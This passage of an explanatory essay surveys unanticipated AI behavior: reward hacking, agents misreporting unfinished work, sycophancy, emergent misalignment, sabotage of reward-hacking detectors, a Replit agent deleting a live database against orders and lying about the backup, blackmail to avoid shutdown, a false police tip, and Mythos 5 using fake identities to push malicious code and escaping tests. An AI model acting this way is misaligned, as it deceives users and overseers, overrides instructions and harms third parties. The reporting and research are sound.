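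This is a secondhand account of one unnamed user's experience, so it is weak evidence on its own. But developers have documented similar behavior. In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its coding agent Codex sometimes falsely claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, including a request to modify code that didn't exist. Williams and colleagues measured how often models claimed to have finished a task or answered a question when they hadn't. They found this in 259 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.4, or about 1 in 390, and at almost the same rate with GPT-5.2. Those figures come from ChatGPT conversations and exclude Codex, so they don't show how often an agent would skip files in a long job.

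A grader that reads only an agent's final summary can encourage the agent to claim work it didn't do, because an agent that opened 11 files and described 80 gets the same score as one that opened all 80. If the developers also reward brevity or low cost, the agent that opened 11 scores higher. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human reviewers tended to prefer longer answers, which look more thorough, so models learned to produce them. Long answers are expensive, he said, so developers then pushed models to be concise, and models pushed too far do less than the user asked without saying so.

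Models can also take shortcuts because of changes to the product rather than training. In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become "lazy", stopping its reasoning early and choosing the easiest action over the best one. Anthropic attributed this to several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. Users can't easily tell whether a model learned such behavior from a grader or a recent product change caused it.

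A grader that can see which files the agent opened can catch a large false claim by checking only a few of them. The agent left 69 of the 80 files unopened, so checking one file at random exposes the claim 86% of the time, and checking three exposes it 99.8% of the time. Small omissions are much harder to catch. If the agent had skipped a single file, checking three would find it less than 4% of the time.

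### Whether these cases were unanticipated

Researchers had predicted reward hacking long before these models existed. Victoria Krakovna was collecting examples by 2018, and the team that trained GPT-5 to write kernels expected it and planned defenses against it. Such behavior may therefore no longer seem unanticipated.

Someone at OpenAI could have been certain that GPT-5.1 would exploit a grader somewhere and still have had no reason to look for sums typed into a browser. A developer who expects "some reward hacking" knows neither what the model will do nor who will be affected, whereas the engineer of the litter robot in Ronald and Sipper's example knows what a missed drink can looks like and how it affects the client. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was a new instance of a known kind of behavior, so it counts as unanticipated under the definition used here. Williams and colleagues call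 it the only significant new misalignment they know of in ChatGPT traffic across the GPT-5 releases they studied, from August 2025 to March 2026.

A new instance of a behavior is not unanticipated if the developers already knew to look for it. OpenAI was already measuring calculator hacking by the time it released GPT-5.4, so the behavior was no longer a surprise, though its frequency could have been. The case of the 80 files is doubtful for the same reason. It surprised the user, but false reports of finished work were public knowledge by 2025, and a developer of coding agents could hardly claim a year later that it hadn't expected them.

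Developers who know what kind of hack to expect can guard against it without predicting its exact form. They can keep the correct answer out of the model's reach, run the scorer separately, hide comments from a labeler, and compare reports with logs. These precautions would have stopped several of the cases above, but not the wedding parties, where the model stayed within the rules and the grader scored text about weddings too highly.

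## Training effects that spread beyond their target

Calculator hacking and the other tricks in the previous section appeared in the kinds of tasks whose graders may have rewarded them. Training can also change a model's behavior in tasks where nobody rewarded the change. A language model uses the same parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, to write jokes, code and medical advice, so an adjustment made for one can alter the others.

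A toy model shows how this works. Suppose a model's tendency to mention goblins depends on two parameters. One, $a$, is active in every conversation, and the other, $b$, is active only when the user has chosen a playful style. If $p$ is the probability of a goblin in a playful conversation and $q$ is the probability in any other, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a+b, \qquad \log\frac{q}{1-q} = a$$

The developer rewards the model for mentioning goblins only in playful conversations. Standard training adjusts each parameter in proportion to its influence on the reward. The parameters $a$ and $b$ have equal influence, so they rise by equal amounts. By the time the odds of a goblin being mentioned have risen ninefold in playful conversations, they have tripled everywhere else. The odds in ordinary conversations will fall only if the developer also trains on those conversations with a reward that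 discourages goblins.

Real models have billions of parameters, and how much a training effect spreads from one context to another depends on how much the two rely on the same parameters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and usually narrower set of examples. The changes on training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with those on the broader test questions.

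Developers rely on training effects spreading beyond their target, since they can't train a model on every question it will get. But they have trouble predicting how far the effects of a given change will spread.

### The wrong goal from correct rewards

A system can learn the wrong goal even if every reward it received was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses its title term for a system that keeps its abilities in a new situation, including those it would need for the intended goal, but behaves as though it had a different goal. This definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

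Their main example came from earlier DeepMind work on agents that learn by watching others. An agent had to visit colored spheres in a simulated landscape, in an order it didn't know at the start. It gained reward when it reached the correct next sphere and lost reward when it reached a wrong one. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed this bot too. It steered competently around obstacles but kept losing reward, even though it could observe its own rewards.

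An expert bot was always present during training, so following it earned much the same reward as visiting the spheres in the right order. When rewards can't distinguish two goals, which one an agent learns depends on chance and on what the learning method favors. The agent's competence made the result worse. It scored far below zero when it followed the wrong bot, but merely got stuck near the top of the map when the researchers turned its view upside down. Shah and colleagues note that an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores about 0 or 1.

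More varied training can help. In another of their experiments, an agent trained on very short games, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on longer games, which included stretches without monsters, switched to collecting apples as intended. But designers have to think of the variation that matters, and in the sphere experiment they would have had to imagine an unreliable guide.

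### The goblins

OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for one optional personality in ChatGPT, called "Nerdy". The company found it in stages:

| When | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1 | Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT was up 175%, and "gremlin" 52% | Nothing specific, as the level did not look alarming |
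| With GPT-5.4, by March 2026 | A bigger rise, concentrated in the Nerdy personality | Retired Nerdy in mid-March, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of training data |
| Testing of GPT-5.5, by April 2026 | Employees saw goblins in the coding agent Codex | Added an instruction against them to the Codex prompt |

The November check happened partly by luck. After users complained that the model was overfamiliar, OpenAI began looking into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins in its responses asked for "goblin" to be added to the list of words to check.

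The GPT-5.4 investigation found that Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Goblins were therefore about 78 times as frequent, per response, in Nerdy conversations as in all others:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

That figure could have causes other than training. In the Nerdy prompt, OpenAI asked for playful language and told the model to enjoy the world's strangeness, and people who choose such a personality may also talk about fantasy games more than most. So OpenAI compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same training tasks that didn't contain those words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

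That reward applied only in the Nerdy condition, but a third of the creature mentions came from outside it. OpenAI found during training that as creature words became more common with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. In the toy model, that would mean almost all of the change was in $a$, the parameter shared by every conversation.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that can carry such a habit further:

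1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in the answers the model writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for the model to imitate.
5. The model produces the tic even more readily.

A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 found many containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

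GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did when not using that personality. This fits the loop, since the reused answers would have carried the habit into GPT-5.5. It isn't proof, because GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may still have been in use. Training one model with only the reward and another with only the reused answers would show how much each contributed. OpenAI says only that the evidence taken together suggests the habit spread from the Nerdy training.

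The mentions of goblins were mostly harmless, and some people liked them. They were also easy to count by searching for the word. If the same process had made a model slightly more willing to agree with its users, there would have been no such obvious word to search for.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar had happened a year earlier. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

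The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a reward signal can reverse which answer training favors by reducing the weight of the primary signal. In a hypothetical example, the primary signal scores a candid answer 2 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 3 points higher. The candid answer wins by 1 point if the primary signal has 80% of the weight, but the flattering answer wins by half a point if the signals are weighted equally, even though neither signal's scores have changed.

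OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good before the release, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert testers, who talk with each model before launch, said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good results and decided to launch, which it later said was the wrong decision.

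By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The cause is less settled than in the goblin case. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, published three days later, gave an "early assessment" that each of the changes may have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects, so part of the problem may not have come from training. The thumbs ratings were also a flawed proxy, so the case is partly one of flawed objectives. Sycophancy was a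 known kind of failure, and OpenAI staff had discussed it in connection with GPT-4o for some time, but they didn't anticipate that this update would produce it.

### Emergent misalignment

Companies can rarely rerun a product's training to isolate a cause, but researchers can do so on a small scale. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, Nature, 2026) reports one such experiment, which revealed a much stranger kind of spread. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for help and the reply consisted only of code with a security hole, without comment or warning. As the researchers expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, doing so more than 80% of the time on new tasks.

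Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, the model said that humans should be enslaved. It suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband hire a hitman. The researchers asked the model eight open-ended questions many times and had another model grade the replies. About 20% were misaligned, meaning broadly harmful or hostile to people, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

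In control experiments, models trained on secure code did not show the effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. The effect was also absent in models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had explicitly asked for it, for instance for a security class. Since only the apparent reason for writing the code differed between the two insecure-code datasets, Betley and colleagues proposed that the assistant's perceived intent during training matters, and not just the content of its replies. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly hostile, while the insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests.

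Training data other than code can have the same effect. The team asked a model to be "evil and misaligned" while continuing sequences of numbers, deleted that instruction, and trained GPT-4o on the 14,927 sequences, which often included numbers such as 666 and 911. The resulting model also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the question had the same format as the training data. Other groups got similar results by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports.

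One explanation is that a model has already learned, from the text it has read, to imitate many kinds of character. The easiest way for training to make it slip security holes into people's code may be to make it more like a malicious character in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested this by finding a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that existed before any fine-tuning and were common to four unrelated kinds of bad training data. Blocking activity along those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding activity along them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These two interventions are better evidence than a correlation, though Betley and colleagues still treat the cause as an open question.

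### How well the result holds up

Several groups have since reproduced emergent misalignment, but its size depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same set of answers with different grading models and slightly different cutoffs, and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on odd but harmless data. The share of its coherent answers that counted as misaligned was 5.88% after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on toilet humor. A rate of around 5% in a small model may therefore mean only that unusual training has weakened some of its earlier good behavior. That doesn't easily explain a gap between 20% and zero, particularly since models trained on secure code with the same procedure didn't show the effect.

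In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round made the model misaligned. Just 40 safe examples seemed to reverse this, and further training on risky advice had little effect. The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again in the third round. They conclude that the evidence for both the misalignment effect and its reversal is less robust than earlier papers suggested.

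The broadest test so far is Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight behaviors, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy, leaving out any test question on the subject of the training data. If a model showed a behavior at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterward, they scored the shift as

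$$\Delta = \frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

which is the share of the remaining room for deterioration that fine-tuning used up. A model that went from deceptive answers 60% of the time to 77% would score 0.425.

Overall average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Control models, trained on the same prompts with good answers, scored near zero. Ministral also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its shift may simply reflect this decline. Qwen's low score may also be an artifact, because the fine-tuning method did not change a major part of that model's unusual architecture.

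Models trained on insecure code, the dataset that started this line of research, gave misaligned answers to the eight questions from the original experiment at a rate of 0.00, rounded to two decimal places. They had still shifted by 0.18 on discrimination, a change that didn't show up on those questions. This doesn't refute the result with GPT-4o, a different model with a different training setup, and Betley and colleagues had already found the effect nearly absent in weaker models. But a particular narrow dataset won't necessarily corrupt a particular model, and a clean score on eight questions doesn't prove that the model is unaffected.

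### Models that learned to cheat in training

In all these experiments, researchers wrote or chose bad examples for a model to imitate. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the same spread could start from reward hacking during ordinary reinforcement learning. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating was possible.

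The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to do worse things that no reward had encouraged, such as cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals. When they asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12% of attempts. Standard safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but not when it worked as an agent.

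One remedy was to tell the model in its training prompts that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model kept cheating, but most of its other misbehavior disappeared. This matches the control experiment in which users asked for insecure code. Training a model on an act seems to cause much less misbehavior elsewhere when the instructions permit the act than when the act goes against them.

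The researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and picked tasks where cheating worked. The study therefore shows that ordinary rewards can produce the effect, but it provides little evidence of how often they do in a normal training run.

### Subliminal learning

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) found that a trait can pass from one model to another through text that has no visible connection with it, unlike the goblins, which anyone could have found by searching the text. In the procedure, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026), the researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes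 names cats far more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues linked this effect to shared starting parameters. They proved that if a teacher and student start from the same parameters, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small training step, then a small enough step of training on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. The proof doesn't cover a teacher that got its trait from a prompt, as the cat-loving teacher did.

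Nief and colleagues think the effect is largely a product of LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a model's original table of parameters, $W_0$, as it is and trains a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here α sets the strength of the correction, and the rank $r$ limits how complicated it can be. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 8 has about 65,000 adjustable values instead of nearly 17 million. In the researchers' experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a preference for wolves passed to the student only at certain ranks. Before fine-tuning, the model named wolves 8.9% of the time. After fine-tuning, it named them 1.0% of the time at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted all the parameters instead of using LoRA.

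The effect also depended on the exact system prompt. The student at rank 32 had trained with a prompt that began by identifying it as Qwen. With no system prompt, it named wolves only 12.9% of the time. A Llama model didn't pick up the teacher's preferences in any of the tests.

This makes subliminal learning look like an unreliable way for traits to pass between open models. The title of Nief and colleagues' paper goes further than their evidence, though, because they could not examine the OpenAI models that gave Cloud and colleagues their strongest and most consistent results. Those models were trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is undisclosed. Whether traits spread this way matters to any developer who relies on filters to clean model-written training text. Deleting every sentence that mentions a goblin removes a visible tic, but it may not remove a disposition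 that the remaining sentences also carry.

### A behavior without an established cause

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reported that when two copies of Claude talked to each other with almost no instructions, they soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence in 90 to 100% of conversations. Many conversations then moved to effusive gratitude and spiritual themes, and finally to emoji, Sanskrit words or near silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and wrote that it had not intentionally trained the models to behave this way. The models also entered this state within 50 turns in about 13% of tests that gave them a specific task, sometimes a harmful one.

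Repetition would explain part of the pattern. Each copy responds to the other's last message and no person changes the subject, so a slight leaning can build up. If each turn had only a 5% chance of drifting into spirituality, and conversations never drifted back, 79% of them would have become spiritual after 30 turns. This would explain why the conversations converge, but not why they converge on bliss rather than another subject.

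The destination may come from post-training, which made Claude warm, curious and open about its own nature, or from the large amount of spiritual writing in its pretraining data. Anthropic did not establish which. Repeating the conversations with versions of the model that had skipped parts of the character training would help to separate the two. (If the leaning is tiny and only shows in very long exchanges between models, the case belongs as much with the conditions of use as with training.)

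### Good effects that spread

If a little bad data can make a model worse in general, good data might make it better. Anthropic had a practical reason to investigate this, because its Claude 4 models had sometimes taken seriously harmful actions in tests using fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to the safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of chat without the software tools that an agent uses. They think the model responded to the unfamiliar setting by falling back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs in dramatic stories behave.

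To reduce misaligned behavior in Claude Sonnet 4, researchers first generated tens of thousands of scenarios very similar to three tests of that behavior, and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well. Its average rate of misaligned behavior on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the training answers so that the model also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

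Another dataset consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. The model had no tools and never had to act, so the conversations hardly resembled the tests. Training on about 3 million tokens (fragments of text) of this advice worked as well as training on some 85 million tokens of scenarios modeled on the tests, and it gave better results on a separate, broader audit. The quality of the answers strongly affected the results. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the misalignment rate was 19%.

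The researchers also trained a model on text that wasn't in the form of a conversation, using documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. Together, these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents survived further reinforcement learning.

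Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they measured a finite set of staged situations, mostly on small and medium-sized models, and they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in training that encourages it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar attempt that failed. Researchers trained a model on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs, but the choice made no substantial difference on realistic chat and agent tests. Differences in the documents, the models or the later training could explain the two companies' opposite results.

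In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. They report that the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, gave a less hopeful summary. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because the advice conversations were the best of many datasets that Kutasov and colleagues tried, and several of the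 others barely worked. The researchers also say that they don't fully understand why their methods work, so a developer would have to train a model on a new dataset to learn how well it works.

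## Behavior that first appears in deployment

Developers can test a model for months and still discover new behavior in the first week after release. Users have longer conversations with it than the testers did, enter strings that no tester tried, and connect it to live databases, public websites and other agents. Each of these uses has revealed behavior that the developers had not seen or had not taken seriously.

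### Long conversations

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of a new version of its search engine Bing, with a chatbot built on a model from OpenAI. Users soon posted conversations in which the chatbot insulted them or insisted that it was still 2022. A week after the launch, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked to it for about two hours. It called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it, told Roose that it loved him, and urged him to leave his wife.

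Microsoft gave its explanation in a blog post on February 15, the day before Roose published the conversation. The company wrote that Bing could become repetitive or drift from its intended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions, especially if a user provoked it. It also said that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

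Both reasons fit the way a chatbot works. Before each reply, the model processes the developer's instructions and the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, and continues that text. If the instructions are 1,000 words long and each exchange adds 300, the instructions make up 77% of the text after one exchange and 10% after thirty. Models don't weigh text simply by its length, but after a long quarrel, most of the text the model is continuing is the quarrel itself.

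On February 17, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. It said that most people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had more than 50 messages. The limit prevented the long conversations that Microsoft blamed for the behavior, but it did not change the model. The company began to relax the limit within days.

Conversation length can't be the whole explanation, though. Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published the chatbot's confidential instructions, asked what it thought of him. Within a few messages, it had looked him up on the web and called him a potential threat to its integrity. Gwern Branwen, who traced the tank legend, guessed at the time that Microsoft had released a new OpenAI model without the usual training on human feedback. Microsoft didn't publish enough about the training to settle the question.

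Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, seems to have overstated the case when he told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". A tester could have had much the same conversation in two hours. A user on Microsoft's support forum had also complained about a rude chatbot called Sydney in November 2022, during an earlier trial, although that trial may have used a different model.

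### Rare inputs

Bing's users triggered the behavior within a few days because long conversations are fairly common. Other triggers are so rare that testers will almost certainly miss them. If an input appears in one conversation in a million, 10,000 test conversations have a 1% chance of including it, while a service with 100 million conversations a day will receive it about 100 times daily.

In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described some very rare strings in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. When prompted to repeat these strings, GPT-3 models often produced an unrelated word, an excuse or an insult. For example, one model responded to the Reddit username in the title with "distribute". Language models process text as tokens from a fixed list. GPT-2 and GPT-3 used a list of about 50,000 tokens and represented each one as a long series of numbers. Rumbelow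 and Watkins found the strings when they compared these representations and noticed a group of odd tokens close to the average of all of them.

The likely cause is a mismatch between the text used to build the token list and the text used to train the models. OpenAI seems to have built the list from text that included a Reddit forum where people count upward together, so the most active members' names became tokens. If the training text contained few posts from that forum, the models had little chance to learn how to handle the names. This is an inference, since OpenAI has not released GPT-3's training data.

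Nobody at OpenAI appears to have predicted the behavior, but a test for it would have taken little compute. A program can ask a model to repeat each of 50,000 tokens. In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Sander Land and Max Bartolo automated the search for poorly trained tokens and found them in many other models. Testing every combination of tokens is impractical, because there are 2.5 billion possible pairs alone. Researchers discovered the behavior while examining a released model, so the discovery is stronger evidence that ordinary use could have triggered it than that ordinary use did.

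### Tools and live data

An agent with access to live data can do much more damage than a chatbot that answers a strange string with an insult. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the application's live database, although Lemkin had told it to make no further changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

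Lemkin's posts from the time are the main record, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. The agent's claim that it "panicked" is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain an error will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened inside the model.

The system failed when the agent acted against an explicit instruction and made a false statement about the backup. The product's design was also flawed, because Replit let the agent change live data during development. Without that permission, the agent could not have deleted the live database, even if it misread an instruction. Masad called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

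*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) systematically examines how easily ordinary requests lead to harm, which stories like Lemkin's don't show. It studies computer-use agents, which operate a computer much as a person does. It defines an unintended behavior as an unsafe action that departs from what the user wanted, although the instruction is harmless and nobody has planted anything malicious in the environment. The definition excludes simple slips, such as clicking "Delete" when trying to save a file, but includes deleting a file because the agent decided the task required it.

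In one example, an agent had to set up a restricted account on a computer. It instead changed the login settings for the whole system to allow a weaker form of login for everyone, which increased access when the user had wanted to limit it.

The researchers started with ordinary tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of computer work. For each task, a language model proposed a plausible harm and a slight rewording of the instruction that made the harm more likely, for instance by leaving out a detail. An agent attempted the reworded task, and an automatic evaluator checked its actions. The system then used the result to revise the wording and try again, under rules that kept the instruction realistic and harmless.

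Jones and colleagues collected 361 of these starting points. Claude 4.5 Haiku eventually did harm in up to 72.5% of those involving the operating system and up to 60.8% of those involving several applications. Human reviewers confirmed 117 successful wordings, and the researchers report that such wordings also led other leading agents to do harm.

Those percentages measure how often a search succeeds, and a search can succeed often even if the failure is uncommon. If each new wording has a 10% chance of leading to harm, twelve attempts will find at least one harmful run 72% of the time. The study shows that harmless instructions can have severe results and that developers can look for such instructions before release, but it doesn't show how often users will write one. The researchers also relied partly on the agents' written reasoning to separate deliberate actions from slips, and they acknowledge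 that this reasoning is an imperfect guide.

### Other people's systems

When an agent can reach the public internet, its mistakes can affect people who, unlike Lemkin, never chose to deal with it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes an automated test in July 2026 in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but had not prohibited submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model used a police tip form to submit a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description.

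The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. If the page had been a copy, the same action would only have created test data in slightly poor taste.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a far more serious case the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge across seven models. In 10 of them, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

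AISI had connected its test to the internet on purpose. In another incident that month, OpenAI models taking a pre-release hacking test broke out of a closed test environment and gained access to part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*.

AISI wrote that it had not anticipated the extent or severity of the behavior. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic had not seen real people deceived in this way in any earlier incident or internal test. Models were already known to overstep the limits of a task, but neither organization had predicted this instance.

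### Whether the model took its target for real

In its reasoning during the test, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", so it might have mistaken them for part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility for AISI by replaying the task from shortly before the malicious submission, with a simulator in place of the internet.

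On a long task, a model works partly from a summary of its work so far. The researchers edited that summary, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it kept attacking in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

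The model attacked even in conditions where it gave the right answer when asked, so a simple factual mistake would not explain the pattern. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they note that they would need details of the training to confirm this.

Mythos 5 often stated that the maintainer was simulated, but its reasons were poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They called this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's conclusions seemed to depend on what would let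 it finish the task acceptably.

The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers knew that the maintainer was real, and people are more likely to overlook a bad argument when its conclusion is true. The mismatch between the model's answers and its actions doesn't have this problem. Explicit reasoning about harm was also often absent, appearing in only 11 to 57% of the runs that included an attack, depending on the model.

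Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine runs, out of AISI's 43 with Mythos 5, in which the model took unsanctioned actions. Anthropic called the model's conduct in the worst run "a severe form of dishonesty" and made its own replays of that run. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started from early points in the run. The figure fell to 13% when Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to real people into the model's earlier reasoning.

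Later in the attack, the same kind of edit had little effect. Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of replays from the middle or late stages, and in 5% when the edited transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic hypothesizes that a kind of "momentum" explains this. The small effect at this stage helps reconcile the two investigations, since AISI made its edits when the model was about to submit the code.

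In AISI's replays of the incident, six of the seven models tested continued the attack at least some of the time, and only Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Newer Anthropic models did much better in Anthropic's replays and in a separate, broader AISI experiment, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that the two organizations don't agree on why. Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognized a test.

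AISI's broader experiment shows why this is hard to settle. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. No other model exceeded 8%, and two never did it. But the possibility of an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, much less often than in the reasoning of the newer Anthropic models. GPT-6 Astra's behavior is also difficult to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results from its tools were fabricated.

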